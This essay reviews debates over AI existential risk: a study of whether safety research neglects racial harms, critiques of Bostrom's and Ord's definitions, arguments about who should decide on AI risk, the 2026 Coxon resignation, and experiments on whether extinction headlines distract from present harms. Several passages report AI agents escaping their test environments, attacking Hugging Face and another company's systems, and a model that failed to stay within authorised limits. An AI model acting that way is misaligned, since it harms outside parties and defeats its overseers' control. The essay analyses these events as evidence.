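Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure whether an elite's values shape which risks count as existential. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought presents one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented humans in general. If she is right, "threats to humanity" will tend to mean threats that could reach him. Silva and Oduro derived three expectations from this and stated what results would contradict them. They then collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They used one language model to sort the papers and another to code those about safety or ethics in more detail. To check the labels, they ran a third model on samples, and one author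 judged the cases where the models disagreed.

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers that year. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities, compared with 77 of 4,226 ethics papers that named Black communities. At that rate, about 40 of the safety papers would have named them, so the gap isn't due to chance.

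The result may partly reflect how the papers were classified. Silva and Oduro told the models to count work on social bias in language models as ethics, unless it presented bias mainly as a safety problem in the most advanced systems. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and say they also used measures that don't depend on the classification, but one of these, how often safety papers discuss race, does depend on it. A better measure is the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race, only three of which described the harm in terms of safety. The most telling examples are failures of safety measures that researchers published as ethics. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case the training that developers use to make a model behave well, harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English.

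Other results fit the theory less well. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts, but under the coding rules a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count. A paper on stopping AI from helping to start a pandemic could therefore go down as one that never mentions harm to people. And hardly anyone in the sample was writing about catastrophe. Research on controlling AI systems, on their scheming, on their dangerous capabilities and on biological risk came to 28 papers altogether, or 1.3% of the safety total. Most of the rest tried to work out what happens inside models, attacked them to find weaknesses, or trained them to behave. (The sample leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophe appears.)

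So if published safety research neglects Black people, it isn't because the papers are mostly about extinction. The reason may simply be that machine-learning researchers write about what models do and rarely about who gets hurt. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is, but they didn't measure severity.

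Silva and Oduro make a stronger case about AI companies' own rules. Many of the large developers publish frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards once a model is capable enough to help people make weapons of mass destruction, to carry out serious cyberattacks, or to escape control. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks contain no such trigger for racial discrimination, however widespread, with NVIDIA and Cohere the exceptions. A company could reply that discrimination is already illegal in many settings, whereas few laws deal with loss of control. Even so, the definition of serious harm in a company's procedures affects what its staff measure and when they have to stop.

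### A genocide that humanity survives

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He classed the theft of a car as personal and endurable. A risk counts as existential only if it is both global and "terminal", meaning it either destroys its victims or permanently cripples their prospects. Genocide was his example of a terminal but local risk, and he mentioned that several Native American nations had disappeared this way. The annihilation of a people fell into a lower category because the rest of humanity carried on. He also wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far had been "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", a phrase that Torres quotes against him.

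Critics object to the choice of unit, because the annihilation of a people is the end of the world for its members. They argue that only someone who expects to be among the survivors would naturally classify it as "local". Silva and Oduro see the same assumption in more recent remarks. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues cease to matter once we are all extinct. That is true, but it applies equally to extinction by an asteroid strike, and nobody thinks that risk is a reason for governments to stop prosecuting discrimination.

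Defenders can say that "existential" describes the extent of a disaster, not how evil it is. A doctor who calls an outbreak an epidemic rather than a pandemic, because it hasn't spread widely enough, isn't belittling the dead. They can add that a field needs a boundary, and that the whole species is the only group that leaves nobody out.

That would be a complete answer if nobody drew conclusions about priorities from the label, but Bostrom did. In 2013 he contrasted efficient philanthropy with "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The reasoning behind this is a short piece of arithmetic. One low estimate of how many people could live in the future, if humanity stays on Earth, is $10^{16}$. Suppose a project lowers the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is $10^{-8}$. Then

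$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8},$$

so the project saves 100 million lives in expectation. On this reckoning it is worth a hundred times as much as preventing a genocide of a million people, even though it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

The calculation supports its conclusion only if we accept two value judgments. The first is that a person who might exist one day matters as much as a person who exists now. The second is that we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes and act on the result. Many philosophers, including some longtermists, are uneasy about acting on tiny probabilities.

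But people who think extinction is reasonably likely don't need the calculation. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades means an expected loss of about 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, even without counting future people. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect it very soon, and that no significant number of them have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Values therefore matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to care about a tiny risk, but settle very little for someone who believes the danger is large and close.

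Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He tries to include smaller disasters by adding the idea of an "existential risk factor", something that makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves us less able to respond to one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies this idea to AI systems that already exist. Genocide could easily qualify too, since it tends to come with war and the collapse of institutions. Critics may find this unsatisfying, because genocide would then count only for the danger it might create for everyone else.

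In Bostrom's 2013 definition, humanity also suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable, equitable life on Earth without much new technology would therefore be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few people outside the field would put a long and contented history in the same category as extinction while leaving out genocide. Bostrom's choice makes sense only if humanity matters most for the vast future it might produce, so the critics are right here that the definition contains a view of what matters.

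### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp both worked in the field they criticised, she at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and he at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought research on human extinction was vital and overdue, but argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field had the wrong methods for it. The paper became a book chapter in 2024. Cremer's later post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, mentions friends and mentors lost over the paper.

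Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. The first is the transhumanist idea that enhanced or digital beings could live far better lives than ours. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, which implies that more happy lives are better, whoever lives them. The third is strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our choices on the distant future can outweigh everything else. Together, these beliefs imply that losing a vast technological future would be the worst thing that could happen. Cremer and Kemp call this approach an "ideal type", a simplified pattern that real authors fit more or less closely. That is a reasonable way to describe a tradition, but it makes their criticism hard to refute, since any particular author can turn out to be an exception.

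Cremer and Kemp argue that few people are total utilitarians or transhumanists. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be a small part of that group. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unusual view may still be correct, and that nobody knows how many members of the public would agree with transhumanists if asked. But they argue that when moral questions are this uncertain, it is risky for an entire field to rely on one answer.

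It is also a convenient answer for the technology billionaires who support the field. Crary (2023) thinks this criticism is incomplete. In her view, longtermism is inherently uncritical of existing political and economic institutions because it grew out of effective altruism, which favours ways of improving welfare that don't threaten the status quo.

Most of *Democratising Risk* is about method. Cremer and Kemp argue that the standard definitions are too vague to use, because they leave unclear how much of humanity's potential must be lost, and how permanently, for a disaster to count as existential, and how probable the disaster must be. Ord hopes to avoid the question of values by saying that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we know what it is. They accept that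 most people would agree about extinction, but think the problem arises with other outcomes.

Cremer and Kemp also think the field looks at risk too crudely. Disaster researchers consider the hazard itself, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how they respond. Existential-risk researchers tend to ask whether a given hazard could kill everyone. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, that wouldn't look like a global catastrophe. But if a nuclear war then destroyed the equipment, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. Someone assessing each hazard separately would miss that danger. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field in search of one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They suspect that the field ranks AI above climate change partly because there is so little evidence about extinction from AI,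 which leaves people free to tell a complete story about it.

The critics are right that a vivid scenario is not necessarily a likely one. But a technology that nobody has built yet has no track record, so researchers who work only on well-documented hazards will study new ones too late. The evidence on AI has also changed since 2021, when Cremer and Kemp could fairly object that the dangerous systems did not exist. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems, although that is very far from causing extinction.

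Cremer and Kemp also accused the field of assuming that nobody can stop a powerful technology, so that the only hope is to develop the safe parts first. They observed that Ord put AI at the top of his list of dangers but recommended research on making it safe, without calling for a delay. As a counterexample to the assumption, they cited the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have discouraged further research. The complaint is now dated because many people in the risk communities have come to hold something like their view on this point. Since they wrote, the Future of Life Institute has called for a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky for an indefinite halt.

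Cremer and Kemp also argue that studying existential risk could itself contribute to a catastrophe. Governments that face a great danger tend to claim emergency powers and keep them, and the threat of human extinction would give a leader who wanted such powers a very strong excuse. In the United States, fear of a sudden nuclear attack led to the president alone being able to order the use of nuclear weapons. Emergency powers may not make people safer, either. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for how severe the disasters were. Bostrom has argued that a civilisation might need ubiquitous surveillance to survive certain inventions, but many people would fear that surveillance as much as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

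Cremer and Kemp propose separating four kinds of work that the usual definition combines: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different kinds of society, the study of what causes global catastrophes, and the study of what could cause extinction. Scientists could then estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on what kind of future is desirable. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, learn from disaster research and climate science, and use a wider range of approaches. They want the field to consider a plausibility threshold, so that its money doesn't go to mere speculation, and to give the public a say in the policies it recommends.

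The separation is the best of these ideas, and it would be easy to make. AI Impacts' surveys, for instance, would be easier to interpret if their most general question separated human extinction from outcomes in which humanity survives but loses power. It wouldn't necessarily make the risk look smaller. A method that accounts for how dangers combine might well produce higher estimates for AI than one that considers each hazard alone.

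### Who may decide

Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, "we will have time to think", and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. The question matters even if every estimate in the field is correct, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what to give up to reduce it. Expertise about the risk doesn't give a person the right to decide that for others. Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that existential-risk scholars are only scholars and decide nothing, and point out that the scholars' ideas had already reached a British prime minister and a report by the UN secretary-general.

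The usual reply to this objection is that extinction harms everyone. A person who smells smoke doesn't need a mandate to shout "fire", and people from any background would want to get out of the building. This is a good defence of giving warnings and pressing governments to act on them.

The fact that extinction would harm everyone is a weaker defence of any particular remedy. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points but delay new medical treatments by ten years. A healthy twenty-year-old and a seventy-five-year-old with cancer might both want humanity to survive and still reasonably disagree about the pause. Their shared interest in survival doesn't determine how to weigh the younger person's small gain in safety against the older person's treatment.

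Some defenders argue that it isn't a problem if one moral outlook dominates research on extinction. Longtermists are unusually common in the field, they say, because they care unusually strongly about extinction, and people with other priorities dominate almost every other field. This division of labour seems fine for research, but less so once the longtermists' conclusions become rules that everyone has to obey.

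The democratic argument applies more strongly to the people who build AI than to the people who warn about it. Anyone can ignore a warning, but a company building a system that might kill everyone is deciding how much risk eight billion people must take, and they cannot opt out. People who believe in the danger therefore have more reason than sceptics to insist on public control.

Public control has its own problems. People who haven't been born can't vote, and a decision by American voters would also affect people in Nigeria and Bangladesh. Voters may also misunderstand the technology. Cremer and Kemp accept that experts can override public intuitions if they have strong arguments for doing so.

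Ordinary residents judged a speculative danger from a new technology without panicking when genetic engineering was in its early days. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was alarmed by Harvard's plans for experiments that combined DNA from different species. It asked for a halt to the riskier work and appointed a board of residents, most with no scientific training, to study the risks. After months of hearing from scientists on both sides, the board recommended that the research go ahead under stricter precautions than the federal government required, and the council agreed.

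Experiments in consulting the public about AI have given participants less power. Bristow and colleagues cite the report of an "alignment assembly", in which the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public which AI risks should come first. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the same organisation to have about 1,000 Americans draft principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. But Anthropic chose to ask how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build more powerful ones, and it was free to ignore the answers. In Cambridge, by contrast, the residents could have recommended a ban, and their council had the power to impose it.

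Polls suggest that a public with that kind of power over AI would currently use it to slow development. But the Cambridge council had an easier task, because it could remove much of the danger to its own residents by regulating a few laboratories. A country that halts AI development is still exposed to the AI that other countries build.

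## Do AI companies gain by warning of extinction?

Voters who want a say in how much AI risk to accept need information about that risk, and the people who know the newest systems best work for the companies that sell them. In September 2026, some of those people said their work might kill everyone, and a public argument began about their motives for saying so.

### The Coxon affair

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate to the pressure they were under. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.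 In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted far less attention. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) counts 169 million views for Coxon's first post within five days, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, and attributes the difference to the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one.

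The press then confused who had said what. Coxon's thread contains no probability, but The Irish Times attributed the 10% estimate to him, as Shyam Sankar later did on CBS, and reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with it. Amodei's words to CNN, as quoted by paddo, were "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", with no number. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee, which omits the most surprising thing about his post, that he wrote it as a current employee. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* made Hubinger's estimate conditional on no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, but his post doesn't include that condition. According to a BBC report reposted by Nairobi Law Monthly, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", a qualification that many accounts left out.

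### What a company might gain

Critics suspect that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products' power, to divert scrutiny from other harms, or to seek rules that shut out rivals. People often conflate these motives, but each would lead a company to behave differently.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour argues that warnings of extinction work as advertising. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On Seymour's account, a machine that could defeat the human race must be worth a great deal to its owner. The danger also gives the company a reason to hurry, he argues, because worse people will build the machine if conscientious people don't. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* made a similar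 charge before Coxon resigned, noting that the companies were issuing their warnings while raising capital on a historic scale.

Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. But he thinks the danger is a fantasy, which needs a separate argument. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, and that researchers talk as if it had goals because this predicts its behaviour, then slip into treating the goals as real causes. He may be right about what goes on inside a language model, but a chess program can beat us without wanting to win in any sense he would accept. The danger depends on whether a system reliably gets round the obstacles people put in its way.

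Seymour applies the same reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Internazionale's Italian summary of his article, he thinks OpenAI's models were doing what their testers had set them up to do, with the tools and loosened restrictions the testers had given them, rather than rebelling. But OpenAI did not mean to attack another company, and a system that harms outsiders while working as built is a safety problem whether or not anyone calls it a rebellion.

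The advertising theory also doesn't explain what Hubinger wrote very well. An office manager who is thinking of giving an AI agent access to the accounts may like to hear that it is powerful, but not that its makers have no plan for controlling its successors. Companies can also promote their models without frightening anyone. Seymour complains that OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, although nobody had peer-reviewed the work and the Clay Mathematics Institute still regarded the problem as unsolved. Hubinger's remark about existing models fits the theory better, since a salesman would be happy for customers to think that today's product is safe and the next one will be astonishing.

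Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, considers speculating about what executives believe a waste of time. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of extinction is a highly convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

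Another explanation for the timing is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes a post in which Coxon called that attack a warning shot. AI companies could also benefit from the warnings without that being the motive for them. But these points matter less to Lennard than they would to someone alleging a plot, because if attention really does move away from present harms, that is a problem even if every executive is sincere.

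An older, academic version of her complaint appears in Deepak P.'s *AI Safety* (2024), which argues that if "safe" means roughly that nothing visibly goes wrong, then software that rejects job applicants because of their race, without having to give a reason, can pass as safe. Deepak P. says the bosses of large technology companies like AI safety because it gives them cover to carry on as before. Companies would gain from that, but the gain comes from a narrow definition of safety and doesn't require them to mention extinction.

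The charge of regulatory capture is that the companies want rules only they can afford to follow. If every developer of an advanced model had to pay for months of outside testing, Anthropic could absorb the cost, but a start-up might not survive it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. A few months earlier, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, had said that his counterpart at Anthropic, Dario Amodei, thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it.

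Philip Ball, in Prospect, helps explain why such a strategy might work. He argues that we have let the industry set the terms of debate, and that it has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond the rest of us. In this myth, their products are so dangerous because the men are so brilliant. Politicians who believe it are likely to ask these men how to write the rules. To counter the myth, Ball thinks critics should challenge the framing rather than the probabilities.

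The charges are hard to reconcile, because a company that wants to avoid scrutiny would want fewer rules, while one that wants to shut out rivals would want more. The Irish Times complains that Silicon Valley has lobbied relentlessly against regulation and that by "guardrails" it means self-regulation. Sacks complained about a company that wanted the government to step in. Both could be right about different companies, but then it is a mistake to talk about "the AI companies" as if they shared one plan.

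### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers in the rationalist community, answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls all of these stories clearly false and gives three reasons: experts outside the big companies are just as concerned, company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the plots would be "incredibly dumb".

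On the first point, he cites the AI Impacts survey. He says most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. This is good evidence that the worry exists outside the companies, but it doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because he gives no separate figure for company researchers.

He also relies on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both now warn of catastrophe. Alexander writes, wrongly, that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google for ten years, and Alexander himself says a few lines earlier that Hinton quit his job there. Hinton resigned in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, as Prospect notes, which still counts against the advertising theory. But Bengio, who has spent most of his career at the University of Montreal,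 is a better example of an unaffiliated expert.

The second reason is more convincing, at least for Amodei. Alexander links to a record of an October 2013 strategy discussion in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he described his work on safety and said he hoped that competing organisations could learn to cooperate. More generally, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt is demonstrably false because the concern is decades old, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product (openparliament.ca).

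Other leaders voiced fears about AI as they were starting AI companies. *On AI Doom* quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Seymour points out that fear of what Google might do with its AI laboratory, DeepMind, was part of the justification for founding OpenAI.

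The dates show that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell a product, but they don't rule out that he benefits from it now. Someone who opens a vegetarian restaurant may have held the same views about meat for years before making any money from them, and may still describe factory farms more vividly on the menu than she otherwise would.

The third reason is that a company would be foolish to tell legislators that its product might kill everyone, since they might ban it. paddo reports that Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell" and that Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill for a pause. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the week of warnings. But a few days of falling prices are weak evidence, and investment in AI had grown enormously over several years in which the industry's leaders regularly mentioned extinction. Companies also sometimes follow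 foolish strategies, and a warning that is bad for the industry may be good for one firm if it is asking investors to believe it will own the most important technology in history. Alexander's argument works against the claim that companies conspired deliberately, but less well against the claim that they fell into a profitable way of talking without planning it.

### What the companies have done

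Lobbying is the most direct test of the capture charge because it shows which rules a company wants. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models, as the theory predicts. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Anthropic's record fits the theory even less well. In 2025 California's legislature considered SB 53, a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdened Anthropic and largely spared the start-ups that Anthropic supposedly wants to hold back. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to federal or European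 arrangements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then helped fund an election-spending group that opposes strict state AI laws, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports regulation.

A critic can reply that large companies accept mild laws to prevent harsh ones, and SB 53 was much milder than the bill that California's governor had vetoed a year earlier. That may well be part of the explanation. But nearly every company wants light regulation, which is different from wanting to shut out competitors.

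Anthropic has also been punished for at least one refusal. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in February 2026 the Trump administration declared the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts, because it would not let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. OpenAI was among the companies that stepped in to do what Anthropic would not. Surveillance is a present harm, so the episode counts against the view that Anthropic talks about extinction to avoid talking about the present. But other evidence is less favourable to the company. The BBC report in Nairobi Law Monthly noted that the Financial Times had reported, in the same week as Coxon's resignation, that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British government institute that assesses AI risks. Anthropic should want the institute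 to see the model if it wants outsiders to take the danger seriously.

OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models in August and September 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved a model planned for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Delays like these are expensive, and a company warning of extinction only for publicity wouldn't need them. But they followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and broke into someone else's computers, and any sensible company would respond to that by pausing. The delays are evidence that OpenAI worries about losing control of its agents, but they are little evidence of whether it expects extinction.

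Neither company has stopped. Axios describes them as going full speed ahead while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Four days later, Amodei wrote in an essay on pacing AI development that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that the two men agree about the danger and disagree about who should be in charge of it.

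Individual employees have done more than their employers to show that they believe their own warnings. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in equity so that he could criticise it. He also says that Coxon probably gave up millions. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and shares vest after six, so he gave up what he would have received by staying another two months. Coxon did not say how much that was. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies. But he suggested a temporary ban, which would be an odd proposal from someone trying to raise the price of those shares.

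Other executives have similar interests and say the opposite. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. Huang sells the chips that every large laboratory needs, and would gain as much as anyone if fear were good for sales, yet he has spent years playing down the danger. Financial interest in AI therefore doesn't predict which side a person takes. The critic's best answer is that companies have different brands. Anthropic sells itself as the careful laboratory, and that reputation is worth more if people think AI is dangerous. This is plausible, but it would explain only one company's marketing, not the fears of Hinton, Bengio and a large share of surveyed researchers.

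### Sincere people can still be wrong

Most of the evidence about conduct concerns whether people believe their own warnings, and on the whole it suggests that they do. Seymour had already granted this, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are accurate. According to Prospect, some of the researchers who met in 1956 to found the field of AI expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. They were experts and, as far as anyone knows, sincere, but they were wrong. Insincere people can also be right. A man who sells burglar alarms profits from telling you about burglaries on your street, but his reports may still be true.

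Axios argues that it would be reckless not to take insiders seriously, because they see models that the public has not seen. That access gives them a real advantage in judging what the next system can do. It helps less in forecasting whether humanity will survive the next ten years, which also depends on what governments do, how fast progress continues and whether alignment research succeeds. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can derive from a test result.

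Incentives can also distort what the public hears without anyone deceiving anyone, because they affect who gets the job. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten seriously fears extinction, and that these people are five times as likely as the others to apply to a laboratory famous for worrying about it. For every 100 researchers, the 10 worried ones then count for as much as 50 of the rest, and they make up

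$$\frac{10 \times 5}{10 \times 5 + 90} \approx 36\%$$

of the applicants. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but a journalist who visits the laboratory will find the fear more than three times as common there as in the profession. One of Hubinger's colleagues wrote in the same exchange that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they tend to be. This might be because senior people know more. It might also be because the most worried people joined first, or because a company that was founded on the worry promotes those who share it.

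Selection continues after people are hired, through media coverage. The linguist Emily Bender complains in Prospect that the news treats people in the industry credulously, whether they are enthusiasts or doomers, and puts critics in the "sceptics box". An Anthropic researcher who predicts the end of the world will also get more airtime than a colleague who expects things to turn out fine. Selection can also make other companies complacent, since someone who fears extinction is unlikely to apply to a company whose chief executive ridicules the idea.

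The people who stay at a company like Anthropic usually believe that AI is dangerous, that somebody will build it anyway, and that it had better be them. Those who think AI is overhyped are less likely to join, and those who think it too dangerous to build tend to stay away or, like Coxon, leave. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* objects particularly to the second belief. It argues that insiders want people to accept AI as inevitable, so that the public discusses how to build it and never whether to. Some people who share the insiders' fear have similar misgivings. *What just happened?*, an essay about the alignment community, criticises that community for almost never challenging AI companies until recently. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* warns that people who join a company hoping to change it are far more likely to be changed by it.

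People can also distrust the companies and still take AI's dangers seriously. Eight days before Seymour's article, the same magazine published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats AI as a source of existential risks, including severe disruption of work, and argues that managing them means confronting the industry's concentrated power. If commercial interests have shaped the insiders' views, the most suspect is their belief that they have to keep building, because Anthropic could carry on if its staff decided extinction was unlikely but could hardly do so if they all agreed with Coxon.

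## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

A sincere warning can still do harm if it leads people to neglect something else. The journal *Nature* raised this worry in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main complaints in the editorial. One is that talk of doomsday pushes nations to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The other is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks.

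Many AI ethics researchers agreed. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to concentrate on today's problems. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and overlook immediate threats. They still want people to take extinction seriously alongside other concerns.

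"Attention" could mean what the public worries about, what the press covers, what funders pay for or what legislators regulate. The hypothesis could hold for only one of these. A voter can easily worry about both biased software and extinction, but a legislature may have time for only one bill.

It also matters whether total attention to AI is fixed. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart is mostly with AI safety, points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that attention to AI safety could come at the expense of AI ethics, or could make people more interested in AI's effects generally, which would help both. For example, a newspaper that runs ten articles a month about AI, all on present harms, might start running six on extinction. If it only has room for ten AI articles, it will run four on present harms. If the new subject interests readers so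 much that the paper doubles its AI coverage to twenty articles, it will run fourteen. In the second case, coverage of present harms has grown by four articles, but its share has fallen from 100% to 70%. People who say there is no distraction usually mean that the amount of attention to present harms hasn't fallen, while critics often seem to be complaining about its share.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

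The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. They preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data.

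Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the results for those ratings. The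 adjusted P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
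| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis predicts, though only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its P value is just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, which is not a good reason to ignore it. But Study 3, which used the same question with a larger sample, found a slight rise. A calculation from the published figures shows that this result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. So if reading about extinction makes Americans take present harms less seriously, the immediate effect is probably very small.

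Häggström reports that in an earlier experiment, in 2023, Friedrich found that people who had first read or heard about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing the problems AI ethics deals with. This fits the rise in Study 1 and isn't very surprising, since someone who has just been told that AI is dangerous may be more willing to believe other bad things about it.

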